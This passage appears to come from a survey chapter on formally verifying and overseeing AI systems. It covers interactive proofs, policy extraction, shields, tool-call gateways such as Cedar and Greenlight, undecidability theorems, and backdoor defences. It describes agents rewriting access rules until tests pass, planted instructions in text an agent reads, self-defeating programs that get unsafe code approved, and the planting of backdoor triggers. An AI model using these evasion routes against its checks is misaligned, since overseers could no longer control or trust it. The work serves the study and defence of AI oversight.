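Every protocol so far assumes that the verifier carries out each check correctly or, in Couteau and colleagues' case, that the disagreement between evaluators has a known limit. Many claims about AI systems, such as that some code does what a plain-language description asks, are too vague for a program to check. Hammond and Adam-Day train a weak but trusted network on labelled examples to question stronger, untrusted ones. They call this a *neural interactive proof* and test several versions on a small graph problem and on code checked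 by language models.

The number of provers and messages limits what such a protocol can establish, even with ideal players. With one prover and one message, a verifier can confirm only claims that have short proofs. With one prover and many rounds, it can confirm everything that Shamir's theorem covers, and a second prover extends the range further. Trained networks may fall short of these limits. Hammond and Adam-Day proved that, in the one-message version, an optimal strategy for the training game need not be a valid proof system. A verifier that is usually right may also have weak points that a prover can find, as the adversary did with KataGo.

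Human verifiers also make mistakes. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, model a person who questions a language model about a claim. The person accepts the claim after enough passed checks and rejects it at the first failure or when time runs out. Only a check with a known chance of exposing a false claim counts as evidence, whatever the language model replies, so a request for clarification doesn't count.

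In one of their examples, an organiser checks that a conference schedule has no conflicts. Suppose the schedule violates one of 20 requirements and each check picks a requirement at random. A check misses the conflict 95% of the time, so the organiser needs 59 checks to bring the chance of accepting a bad schedule below 5%. If she misjudges 1% of checks, a perfect schedule has only a 55% chance of passing all 59. More checks would make her less likely to accept a bad schedule but more likely to reject a good one.

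Freivalds' check on a matrix product does much better, because each check exposes a wrong product at least half the time. Five checks reduce the chance of accepting a wrong product to about 3%, and a person who misjudges 1% of checks still accepts a correct product 95% of the time. Zhang and colleagues give a similar example with assumed figures for mental effort. In it, five random checks meet both error targets, but multiplying the matrices directly with the same effort does not.

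A claim that a policy is safe in every situation is more like the schedule than the matrix product. If the policy fails in one situation out of a billion, a randomly chosen situation has a one-in-a-billion chance of exposing the failure. Interactive proofs for large computations avoid this problem by having the prover encode the whole computation so that a single error affects most of the random checks. A person can't do the arithmetic for these checks by hand, so she has to rely on a program, and the claim must be precise enough for the program to check.

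A learned judge could take the person's place, but Zhang and colleagues point out that language models acting as judges are biased by an answer's length, its position and whether they wrote it themselves, and a prover could exploit this. The guarantee therefore needs a limit on how often the judge accepts a false claim, whatever strategy the prover uses. High average accuracy does not ensure this.

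Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations on two sets of difficult questions, with one language model defending an answer and another questioning it. For some pairs of models, but not others, the answers that the questioner accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest. When the researchers told the first model to defend wrong answers, the questioner rejected most of them. No people took part, so the simulations don't show how reliably a person would carry out the checks.

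## Guarantees from replacing or restricting the policy

An overseer can avoid verifying a network by removing its direct control over what the agent does. She can train a simpler policy to imitate the network and install that policy instead, or she can keep the network and have another program check every action it proposes and block the unsafe ones. Either way, the proof is about something much simpler than the network, so the network can be any size.

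### Copying a network into a decision tree

A *decision tree* picks an action by asking yes-or-no questions about what the agent observes, such as whether the pole's angle is above a certain value. Each answer leads to another question or to an action. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, describe VIPER, a method that trains a tree to imitate a network:

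1. The network controls the agent, and the program records each state and the action the network chose there.
2. The program trains a tree to choose the same actions in the recorded states.
3. The tree controls the agent. Its mistakes lead to states that the network would never have reached, so the program asks the network what it would do there and adds the answers to the record.
4. The program repeats the second and third steps, 80 times in one experiment, and keeps the tree that performs best.

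A small tree can't copy every decision the network makes, so VIPER trains it more often on states where a wrong action would greatly reduce the total reward. It identifies these states using the network's estimates of the total reward that would follow each action.

Suppose an agent starts in the middle of a corridor, with a reward of 99 under a hatch at the left end and a reward of 98.5 at the right end. Its neural network walks left and goes down through the hatch. A decision tree that always goes left matches the network at every step except the last and earns nothing, while a tree that always goes right never matches it but earns 98.5. Ordinary imitation learning picks the first tree because it counts disagreements, but VIPER picks the second.

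In the Atari game Pong, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes (questions and final actions together) for a perfect score, while ordinary imitation needed 7,967. The table shows Bastani and colleagues' results. Each score is the tree's average reward, followed in brackets by that of the policy it copied, where they reported it.

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Score | What they checked | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
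| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 (21) | How far a state can change before the action does | Under 3 s per state |
| A toy version of Pong | 31 | 250 (250) | The tree never loses | Under 5 s |
| Pole on a cart that moves right | 3 | 200 (200) | The pole stays up for ten steps | 1.5 s |
| Pole on a cart, balancing | 3 | 200 | The system settles when it starts near upright | 3.9 s |
| Simulated running robot (half-cheetah) | 9,757 | 4,014 (4,189) | Nothing | – |

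Trees are easy to verify because the thresholds in their questions divide the states into simple regions, and the tree follows one simple rule in each. For Atari Pong, the researchers compared this with Reluplex, the solver that checked the ACAS Xu networks. They trained a network on the same seven numbers that the tree uses and used Reluplex to answer the same question about five states. It took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of them and had not finished the fifth after an hour. Its answers were accurate to 0.1, compared with 0.00001 for the tree.

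Nobody had equations for the Atari game, so the researchers couldn't prove that the tree wins it. They instead built a toy version in which a ball bounces around a box and the player moves a paddle along the bottom. To prove that the tree never loses, it is enough to show that a ball starting in the upper half always gets back there within 40 steps. Z3, a general-purpose solver for logical formulas, found a counterexample. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle swings back and forth and can miss it.

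The tree had played 50 perfect games before that. The researchers could fix the problem either by adding one question at the top of the tree that leads to a safer action in such cases or by making the paddle one unit longer. Z3 then proved that no counterexample remained.

The cart-pole proofs are narrower than the table suggests. One covers only ten time steps and replaces the equations of motion with a linear approximation. The other shows that the system settles if each of its four state variables starts within 0.03 of zero, again under approximate equations. For that proof, the researchers had to copy a conventional controller that plans with a model of the cart. The original network kept the pole up in every run, but neither it nor its copy made the system settle.

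The proof covers only the tree, so an overseer who wants the guarantee must use the tree instead of the network. The toy Pong network did not share the tree's counterexample, but the researchers could not tell whether it had others.

### When no small tree will do

A 3-node tree can be read as a statement of the policy, since it tests one condition on the cart and pole and pushes accordingly. The half-cheetah tree has 9,757 nodes, too many for anyone to follow as a description of how to run. It also scored about 4% less than the network.

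Verification also gets harder, because to prove something about ten steps, a solver may have to consider every sequence of regions that the agent could pass through. The 3-node tree has two regions, which give 1,024 sequences, while the half-cheetah tree has 4,879 regions, which give nearly 10^37. A good solver can rule out most of these sequences in groups, but a large tree still lacks much of the advantage that a small tree has over a network.

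Trees also need inputs that are each meaningful on their own. The Pong tree receives the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle rather than the screen image, because a single pixel reveals little about where the ball is. Another program has to extract these numbers, and the proof is only guaranteed to hold if they are correct. For an agent that reads web pages and writes emails, nobody knows a short list of numbers that would be enough to choose its next action.

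### Blocking unsafe actions

When the overseer can't replace the network, she can still restrict its actions. A *shield* is a program that sits between the policy and the environment and lets through only actions that keep the agent safe. Building one requires a model of the environment and a safety property, but no knowledge of the policy.

Take the agent with momentum, which must stay between −10 and 10 and can change its speed by at most 1 per step.

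1. Before the agent starts, the designer works out which states are recoverable, meaning that some sequence of actions keeps the agent inside the limits for ever. These are the states where braking now would stop it in time, as the barrier function for this agent expresses.
2. At each step, the policy proposes an action, and the shield uses the environment model to compute the next state.
3. If that state is recoverable, the shield lets the action through. If not, it substitutes one that leads to a recoverable state, such as braking.

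Suppose the agent is at position 4 with speed 3, and the policy proposes to accelerate. The agent would move to position 8 with speed 4. That is inside the limits, but even with the hardest braking it would reach 11 on the next step, which is outside them, so the shield blocks the action. Keeping the same speed takes the agent to 7, and braking from there takes it to 9 and then 10, where it stops, so the shield allows that action.

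Every recoverable state has at least one action that leads to another recoverable state. If the shield allows only such actions, then by induction an agent that starts in a recoverable state never leaves the limits. The proof doesn't depend on how the policy chooses actions, so it holds for a network with a trillion weights as well as for a random policy. A shield that checked only the next position would have let the agent accelerate until it had no safe action left.

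The check takes a few additions and multiplications, far fewer than even the small pole-balancing network needs. Measured run-time overhead can also be small on more realistic systems. In *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2019) paired networks with simple verified programs that take over when a network's action would take the system outside a proven invariant, and reported low overhead across a range of control tasks.

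The larger drawback is usually that the agent achieves less. A cautious shield blocks useful actions, and a policy trained without the shield may keep proposing the same forbidden action and make no progress. Designers can avoid some of this by training the policy with the shield in place, or by giving it the list of allowed actions before it chooses.

If the environment model includes wind or sensor errors, the recoverable set has to shrink to allow for them, so the shield blocks more.

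### Rules for tool calls

An agent built on a language model acts through *tool calls*. The model writes a structured request, such as one to refund $80 on a particular order, and an ordinary program carries it out. *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, from Amazon's cloud computing business AWS, argues that controls belong at the tool call. AWS advises customers to treat the model as untrusted, partly because text it reads can contain planted instructions.

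AWS's product is a gateway between the agent and its tools. It blocks every call that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids a call overrides any rule that permits it. (AWS calls these rules policies, but they limit the agent's actions and don't choose them.) Companies write the rules in a language called Cedar. One example allows bulk discounts only for platinum customers who order at least 50 items, and never on limited editions or seasonal specials. The gateway also hides from the agent any tool that the rules would always block.

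Cedar has no loops and no memory, so a program can turn a set of rules into a formula and prove facts about every possible request. AWS describes three kinds of result:

- A rule allows nothing or everything. A refund rule that requires the customer's tier to be both gold and platinum can never apply.
- Two rules conflict. If one permits gold customers refunds below $100 and another forbids them refunds below $500, they get no refunds at all.
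- A change makes the rules looser or stricter. Suppose a company blocks discounts on limited editions, then changes the rule to block them only for orders of more than 200 items. The rule now has an extra condition and looks stricter, but an order of 73 limited-edition items, which the old rule blocked, now gets the discount.

These proofs cover only the rules. The guarantee about the agent comes from the gateway, which evaluates each call when the model makes it. If the gateway works correctly, it blocks every forbidden call that reaches it, whatever the model proposes. But an agent with another route to the same database can bypass it.

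The guarantee also covers only what a call contains. The customer's tier comes from a login token that the model can't alter, but the order quantity and product types come from the model. The gateway can check that a refund is below $500, but not that the goods were damaged.

### Greenlight and Google's verifier

On 1 December 2026, AWS released a preview of Greenlight, a service that builds on these methods. According to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026), a language model drafts rules from a company's procedures, security standards and logs of past tool calls. A reasoning program then flags conflicts and looks for paths to resources that the agent shouldn't reach. Before accepting a change, staff can see which recorded calls it would have blocked. Approved rules go to the gateway or to Strands Box, a closed environment for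 running agents, where the agent can't change them.

Shawn Bice, an AWS vice president, compared the proofs to chess in *A 'Doctor Strange' moment for AI?* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Each piece has fixed moves, just as an airline's agent can only cancel, refund or change a ticket. The program checks every combination of moves "within that world model" for one that breaks a rule, such as never leaving a passenger stranded. If it finds none, the rule is proved.

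AWS's managers differ in how much they claim for this. Its chief executive, Matt Garman, said at the launch that the logic leaves "no chance of misinterpretation" and no way for an agent to break a specified rule (ITWeb, 2026). The director of AgentCore promised "100 percent enforcement" (Millward, 2026, *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*). Bice was more careful, saying in the Czech magazine Computertrends (*AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí*) that the proof holds only for the rules and the system that the customer has specified and modelled, and that Greenlight is one tool among several.

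Bice's version is the accurate one, because misinterpretation can enter when the language model turns ordinary sentences into rules. Suppose a company requires a manager's approval when refunds on an order total more than $500, but the draft rule checks each refund separately. Two $300 refunds on the same order then go through without approval. The draft rule contradicts nothing, so a search for conflicts won't flag it, and a person has to notice the error.

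The airline's rule is even harder, because being stranded happens to a passenger and isn't a property of a tool call. The company might translate the rule as "cancel a ticket only if the passenger has a confirmed seat on another flight". An agent can follow this perfectly, and a storm can still ground the other flight and strand the passenger. The proof would remain correct about the system the company modelled.

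In August 2026, Google announced a verifier for its Common Expression Language (CEL), in which many cloud systems write their access rules. The verifier checks the rules themselves. The German article *Google lässt den Z3-Theorembeweiser über KI-geschriebene Zugriffsregeln wachen* describes it in detail. Google is concerned that AI agents now write and rewrite such rules, and that an agent can adjust a rule until it passes every existing test and still get other cases wrong.

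In one of Google's examples, a rule allows network ports 80 and 443, but only on production systems. An agent shortens the condition to "production and port 80, or port 443". Since "and" binds more tightly than "or", the new rule also allows port 443 outside production. The verifier, which uses Z3, finds this case. In another example, an engineer assumes every request uses either a port up to 80 or one above 1024, and the verifier returns port 81 as a counterexample.

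Companies can also write a condition that must hold for every input, such as that only administrators can put a privileged program into production without approval. If a rule calls a function that the verifier can't analyse, the verifier returns "inconclusive". A proof from this tool covers only what a rule returns for given inputs. It doesn't show that those inputs are true, for instance that a person marked as an administrator should be one, and a separate system has to enforce the rule on each request.

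NVIDIA is working on the same problem for long-running agents, whose permissions change as they work. *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents* (Watson, 2026) presents a way to encode all the permission rules of NVIDIA's OpenShell system as logical formulas.

### Rules about sequences of calls

A rule that checks one call at a time has the same weakness as a shield that checks only the next position. If each refund must be below $500, an agent can still make a hundred refunds of $499. Cedar can't express a limit on the total, because it returns the same decision for the same request regardless of what happened before.

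In mid-2026, AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to an agent's earlier tool calls. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026), a rule can check whether something has happened within a period, how many times, with how many different values, and what the amounts add up to. A company can therefore require approval before an action, or stop an agent from contacting outsiders once it has opened confidential files. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, customers can first run such a rule in a mode that records its decisions without enforcing them.

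These rules are easy to get wrong. Suppose a rule limits the total of completed transfers to $5,000, and an agent sends three requests for $2,000 at the same moment. The rule allows all three, $6,000 in total, because none has completed yet. Changing "completed" to "requested" in the rule would block the third.

A program that proved facts about all sequences of calls could find such a mistake, but the tools that analyse Cedar don't work on Dogwood's conditions. A company that uses these conditions gets stricter control over each call but gives up the proofs about its rules. The decisions also depend on a complete and genuine record of past calls, and they can take longer as the record grows.

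Even Dogwood checks only what has already happened. The shield for the agent with momentum works because it can compute where each action leads and whether the agent can recover from there. To do the same for a software agent, a designer would need a model of what happens after an email goes out or a customer loses a booking, and no rule language provides one.

### Guaranteed safe AI

A proposal from 2024 would supply such models for AI in general. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues, asks for three things:

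- A *world model*, a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the world.
- A *safety specification*, a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier*, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification in that world model, in a form that others can check.

The proofs about ACAS Xu encounters already have versions of all three components. The proposal is new in aiming to provide them for systems that act across many fields, with AI doing much of the work of writing models and finding proofs. It grades each component. For world models, the lowest grade is having none, which leaves every assumption implicit in the training data. Learned simulators rank higher, and models that experts have audited or that have been proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws rank higher still.

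Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research for the government, set up a programme along these lines in 2024. The programme's director, Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the proposal, published a revised plan, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026 (Ammann, 2026). She writes that the original aim was to show advanced AI working under mathematical guarantees in business and safety-critical settings. This was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should run only behind a "gatekeeper", a framework that checks it against such guarantees.

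AI progressed faster than the programme had expected, so ARIA moved £18 million from fine-tuning machine learning models to tools for writing and checking proofs. Ammann also judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient instead. It runs until the end of 2027.

The tools are for large numbers of AI agents that write models, specifications and proofs in parallel, while a small, trusted program checks the results. Many of the programme's targets for verification are now things the agents produce, such as software, hardware designs and control systems. As with Amit and colleagues' common divisors, a proof is valid no matter who produced it, but it doesn't cover anything else the agent did while writing the program.

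### The dispute over world models

Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) directly criticizes such plans. Dickson accepts that proofs about software and mathematics can be strong. But a proof about the physical world applies only to a model of it, and Dickson thinks the dangers that worry people most involve processes too complicated to model well. Even a good model needs accurate measurements of the starting conditions, which are often impractical to collect.

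The overseer of a machine that makes DNA to order can prove that it never makes any sequence on a list of known dangerous ones, because checking a sequence against the list is a string comparison. To prove that the machine never makes anything harmful to people, she would need a model of how an arbitrary sequence affects the human body, which nobody has.

Defenders of the proposal answer that a model only has to include everything that could happen, not predict what will. For example, the overseer of the agent on the line assumes that the wind can be anything up to 0.1 and proves safety for every wind within that limit. Ammann wants the programme's modelling languages to express this kind of uncertainty, where nobody can assign probabilities, as well as the kind that probabilities can describe. For the DNA machine, a cautious designer could allow only sequences that experts have approved.

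This addresses the demand for accurate prediction, but someone still has to establish the limits, and the wider they are, the less the agent can do. A machine that makes only approved sequences is of little use to a laboratory that studies new ones. If the limits must cover everything a persuasive chatbot could possibly do to its users, probably no useful chatbot would pass.

Ammann also proposes monitoring the system as it runs to check whether observations still fit the model. A gust of 0.3 would show the overseer that her assumption of 0.1 was wrong. This helps when the agent has somewhere safe to retreat to and the mismatch appears before the harm. An unexpected gust at position 10, however, would break the limit in the same step that it revealed the error.

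### The dispute over specifications

The other objection is that nobody can write down what "safe" means for a general agent. Ammann largely concedes this in the plan. As proofs become easier to produce, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to understand and audit. The programme therefore funds tools for drawing out what people want and looking for edge cases and hidden assumptions. It also funds research on how to combine the preferences of people who disagree about acceptable risk.

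One specification in the plan limits the probability of harm relative to what would happen if the system did nothing. People then need to recognise harm but don't have to describe a good world. But the comparison depends on what doing nothing means. If an AI system already balances a power grid, doing nothing causes a blackout, and almost any behaviour looks safe by comparison. The designers would have to compare the system with the previous controller instead, and choosing that baseline requires a judgement that they can't replace with a proof.

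AI can help by proposing specifications and pointing out cases that people have missed. That help needs checking if the AI system under suspicion also writes the model. A small trusted program can confirm that a proof follows from its assumptions, whoever wrote the proof, but it can't detect that the model leaves out a way for the system to cause harm.

ARIA's first application area is cybersecurity, where Dickson's objection is weakest, because what a program does follows almost entirely from its code and the design of the computer. Even so, a proof that a server never releases a record without the right password doesn't rule out an employee giving someone the password over the phone.

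## What theory shows to be possible and impossible

Even with a perfect environment model and an agreed definition of harm, an overseer couldn't verify every possible agent. Mathematicians proved general limits on such checks decades ago. These limits apply to methods that must work for every program, or for every model a supplier might send, while most overseers have to judge one particular agent. The theorems therefore don't show that nobody can verify advanced AI, although several recent papers cite them as evidence for that claim.

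### Rice's theorem

In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice proved that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. The theorem applies to what programs do, not to how their code is written. A procedure can easily tell whether a program is shorter than 100 lines, but no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it ever deletes a file.

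Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, apply the theorem to AI and explain it with a program that defeats its own checker. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program is safe. A program can contain the checker and have access to its own code, so someone could write one that works like this:

1. It runs the checker on its own code.
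2. If the checker's answer is "safe", it does something unsafe.
3. If the answer is "unsafe", it does nothing.

No checker can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program behaves safely. If one existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on itself, then acts unsafely if the checker calls it safe and safely if the checker calls it unsafe, so either answer would be wrong. A checker can still be sound if it sometimes gives no answer or handles only a restricted kind of program. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) points out that Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that decides the question for every function, but not a procedure that decides it for a particular one.

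An ordinary neural network is a restricted kind of program. Each run takes a fixed amount of computation and the input has a fixed number of bits, so, as Melo and colleagues note, a computer could in principle try every input. The pole-balancing network takes four 32-bit numbers, which gives 2^128 possible inputs. That is far too many to try, but verifiers can prove facts about such a network without doing so. Rice's theorem does not rule out these proofs, although the problem is NP-hard, which makes some networks intractable to verify.

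Whether an agent is safe can become undecidable if the agent runs a network in a loop. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, Melo, Máximo and colleagues point out that such an agent may never stop, so a judge that waits for its final output may wait forever. Limiting the number of steps makes the question decidable again, though not necessarily quick to answer. They recommend building agents from parts with proven properties, combined in ways that preserve those properties. Their simplest design replaces any output that fails a check with an approved default, much as a shield does.

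### Proving danger and proving safety

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a gatekeeper that decides whether to run programs written by an AI assistant. If a program ever performs a forbidden action, the gatekeeper can prove it by running the program in isolation until it does. But no method can prove safety for every safe program, even with unlimited time.

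One of Pérez-Acle's examples is a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, so the program is safe if and only if the conjecture is true. A gatekeeper that certified the program would have proved the conjecture. Nobody has found a counterexample below 4 × 10^18, so the program would not perform the forbidden action in any feasible test run.

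For every sound gatekeeper, somebody can write down in advance a safe program that the gatekeeper will never certify. The program searches all possible certificates for one that the gatekeeper would accept as proof that the program itself is safe, and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. A sound gatekeeper never accepts such a certificate, so the search never ends and the program never performs the action. For four simple gatekeepers that Pérez-Acle tested, the program was only about 940 characters longer than the gatekeeper.

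Anyone who trusts the gatekeeper can see that this program is safe, although the gatekeeper can never certify it. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) proves a closely related theorem, that a system cannot match human reasoning about whether programs halt if it is accurate and people trust it to be.

If every program must stop after T steps, the gatekeeper can check each one by running it in isolation for T steps. Pérez-Acle proved that no checker that is always right can be much faster on every program, because a program can run the checker on itself and do the opposite of the verdict if the verdict arrives before time runs out. In simulations with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps, each of eight checkers faced a program written to defeat it. The only checker that was right every time ran the program for all T steps.

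Random programs are much easier to check. Of 2.2 million that Pérez-Acle generated, 1.6% were unsafe. A test of 8 steps missed 30% of the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, the longest generated, but a test of 128 steps missed no unsafe programs of any length. The difficult cases are programs written to defeat the checker, and a capable agent that wanted its code approved could write one.

A gatekeeper doesn't have to judge every program correctly. According to Pérez-Acle, it needs a checkable list that includes every program it must allow and none that it must refuse. For example, the eBPF verifier, which checks extensions to an operating system's kernel, admits the extensions it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some safe ones. Developers can rewrite a rejected program until the verifier can prove it safe.

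### Undecidability and AI alignment

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) cites Agarwal's result that no procedure can decide a non-trivial alignment property for every system that can run arbitrary programs. But Großmann grants that such worst-case results don't imply that every restricted system is hard to verify.

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies to Melo and colleagues that finite hardware does not make alignment verifiable. The argument relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can list all the logical statements that hold in every finite structure. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a program can decide whether one fixed, finite system is safe, but argues that a guarantee must cover every configuration the system might later run on.

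Even then, the theorem rules out only a method that works for all statements. Particular statements about every finite size often have short proofs. For instance, the proof about the agent on the line works for limits of −N and N for every positive whole number N.

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) extends Gödel's incompleteness theorem to AI, and *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) builds on that work. Hasan defines a case as a record of an input, an output and a policy, and its complexity as the length of the shortest program that produces the record. Hasan proves that, beyond some level of complexity, a fixed proof system can never prove both that a case complies with the policy and that it is that complex. The paper concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases.

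That conclusion doesn't follow, because the proof may fail only on the claim about complexity. If the policy is that a car stays ten metres behind the one in front, a program can check the distance in every record, however complex the rest of the record is. Hasan's recommendation that each output come with its own proof is still good where a direct check would take too long.

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* uses theorems by Gödel and Turing to argue that sufficiently expressive AI systems will behave unpredictably. An unpredictable system can still be verifiable, as the agent on the line shows.

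### Behaviour that inspection cannot find

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are models with planted behaviour that no efficient inspection of the weights can distinguish from clean ones, as Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) recount in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*.

This limit also applies to proofs. A sound verifier never accepts a model whose planted behaviour breaks the safety property. If the verifier is also efficient, it can prove almost none of the clean versions safe, because accepting more of them would distinguish them from the models with planted behaviour.

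Researchers call planted behaviour a *backdoor* and the input that sets it off a *trigger*. A defender who hasn't found the backdoor in the weights may still be able to flag the trigger when it arrives, or use the model in a way that makes the backdoor harmless.

### Flagging the trigger

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study the first of these options as a game:

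1. The attacker chooses a yes-or-no function from some class, and a distribution of inputs.
2. A trigger is drawn at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a second function from the class. It gives a different answer on the trigger but agrees with the original on all but a small share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input, or the altered function with the trigger, and has to tell which.

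The trigger has to be random. If the attacker could choose it, either of two functions that differ only on that input could be the original, and there would be no way to tell which one was.

The defender can win by learning a replacement for the function. She draws random inputs, collects the function's outputs on them, and uses these to predict what a function in the class would output on the suspect input. She repeats this with fresh random inputs and flags the suspect input if most predictions disagree with the function's actual output.

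Suppose ε is one in 10,000 and the defender uses 2,000 inputs each time. At most 20% of the samples then contain an input where the two functions differ. The accuracy of the predictions depends on the *VC dimension* of the class, the largest number of inputs on which its functions can produce every combination of answers. A class of functions with a single threshold, like those in the PAC verification example, has a VC dimension of 1. For a class with a VC dimension of 10, the defender wins at least about 98.5% of the time.

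Christiano and colleagues proved that, with unlimited computing power, a defender can win reliably only if ε is small compared with 1 divided by the VC dimension. With limited computing power, she can defend any class she can learn efficiently. But they also proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence exists for the class of all circuits of moderate size.

Decision trees have a much faster defence, which uses only the number of questions the tree asks before answering. Suppose the inputs are random 64-bit strings, each question reads one bit, and the tree has at most 1,000 end points. An end point reached after k questions receives one in 2^k of all inputs.

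If the attacker may change the answer for at most one input in 2^40, the trigger must take at least 20 questions to reach an end point in the original tree, the altered tree, or both. In the original, a random input takes that many with probability at most 1,000/2^20, about 0.1%. The long path is therefore almost always in the altered tree, so the defender flags any input that takes 20 questions or more.

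Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic because it uses the process that produced the answer. The Alignment Research Center, where they did this work, hopes to develop similar defences for neural networks. Simple mechanistic defences can fail. Christiano and colleagues describe a logical formula that differs from a clean one on a single input, yet every gate in it receives each combination of signals at least one time in eight, so a defender who looked for rare combinations at individual gates would find none.

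Backdoors are studied as a model of an AI system that behaves well in training and badly later. The comparison is imperfect, because nothing forces such a system to misbehave on a randomly chosen input. A defence that learns a replacement model may also reproduce the problem, since a similar learning process created it. However, developers have the full training record, which the defender in the game lacks.

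### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser and colleagues compare their method to washing hands, which removes germs whether or not anyone has seen them. The method relies on knowing something about the right answers, not about the model.

Suppose the correct answer for each whole number x from 0 to 99 is the last two digits of x times a secret number. A supplier's model answers 95 of the 100 inputs correctly, and the supplier chose which five it gets wrong. A user wants the answer for 13, which may be one of those five.

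1. The user picks a random number, say 46, and adds it to 13 to get 59.
2. The model gives 13 for the input 59 and 22 for the input 46.
3. The user subtracts 22 from 13 and adds 100 because the result is negative, which gives 91.

If the secret number is 7, this answer is right, because 7 × 13 = 91. The user never needs to know the secret number. Each of the two inputs is equally likely to be any of the 100, so each has a 5% chance of being bad, and one attempt fails at most 10% of the time. After many attempts, the most common answer is almost certainly right, wherever the supplier put the errors.

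Goldwasser and colleagues extend the idea to answers that are close to a linear or polynomial function of many variables, and to some yes-or-no functions, including shallow decision trees. In the linear case, they query the supplier's model at two random points on a line through the input and extrapolate. Learning a linear function of 1,000 variables from scratch takes on the order of 1,000 labelled examples, while their basic method needs none. But the supplier's model has to be very precise on most inputs, with errors about 20,000 times smaller than the error the user will accept.

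The user can check the model's average accuracy with a modest random sample, but has to assume that the right answers follow a formula of the required form. This assumption may be reasonable when fitting a physical law, but nobody knows of a comparable formula for the right next action of an agent that answers emails.

### Rules planted through training labels

An attacker may only be able to add poisoned examples to the training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attacks in which the secret rule that identifies triggers affects training only through the labels of those examples.

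The proof is that if training on labelled examples produces a model that follows the secret rule, the training procedure is a way to learn that rule. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and obtain a working copy. If no efficient procedure can learn the rule, the attacker can't plant it this way either.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, whether a list was a trigger depended on a secretly weighted sum of all 16 numbers. With 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models applied the easy rule correctly on 86% to 94% of new lists, and the defender's copies on 85% to 93%. On the hard rule, both were right about half the time, no better than guessing. On three attacks from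 earlier research, the attacker's models averaged 79% to 90% and the defender's copies 80% to 88%.

The defender needs representative, correctly labelled examples of triggers, which may be hard to get. Kaneko tried an existing tool that searches a model for likely triggers. Its examples were good enough for rules that required up to eight particular strings to appear together, but most runs failed with ten. The theorem also does not cover attackers who can do more than choose labels, such as those who edit the weights. It helps a developer who trained on data from strangers more than an overseer who received a finished model from a stranger.

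### Approving an agent without predicting it

An agent that designs a successor or rewrites its own code has to judge the new system before that system has acted. In *Vingean reflection*, Yudkowsky (2016) uses the title phrase for reasoning about a thinking system whose exact outputs one can't predict.

The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that played the world champion Garry Kasparov, didn't know which moves it would make, but they knew how it searched through possible continuations. From this they concluded that it was trying to win and was reasoning effectively toward that goal.

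The designer therefore has to reason about every action the successor might take, as in the proof about the agent on the line.

Gumbau Mezquita also applies Rice's theorem to procedures that rewrite systems. If such a procedure turns some safe systems into unsafe ones, then under some technical conditions no algorithm can tell for every system whether a rewrite will preserve its safety. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting guarantee. But a designer can choose a procedure that never breaks the safety property, for example one that can't change the motor limiter of the agent on the line.

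### Löb's theorem

Verification is harder if the successor can rely on its own reasoning. Suppose agent A takes an action only if it can prove in some proof system T that the action is safe. A is considering building agent B, which follows the same rule with the same system. B is faster, so it will find proofs that A has no time to look for. To approve B, A has to prove in T that whenever T proves an action safe, the action is safe.

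Martin Löb proved in 1955 that this kind of trust in a system's own proofs is almost never available. If T is a sound system that can handle basic arithmetic, and T can prove "if T proves S, then S is true" for some statement S, then T can already prove S. Löb's proof constructs a self-referring sentence L in T that means "if T proves L, then S is true".

1. T can verify its own proofs. So T can prove that if T proves L, then T also proves that it proves L.
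2. L and "T proves L" together imply S. So T can prove that if T proves L, then T proves S.
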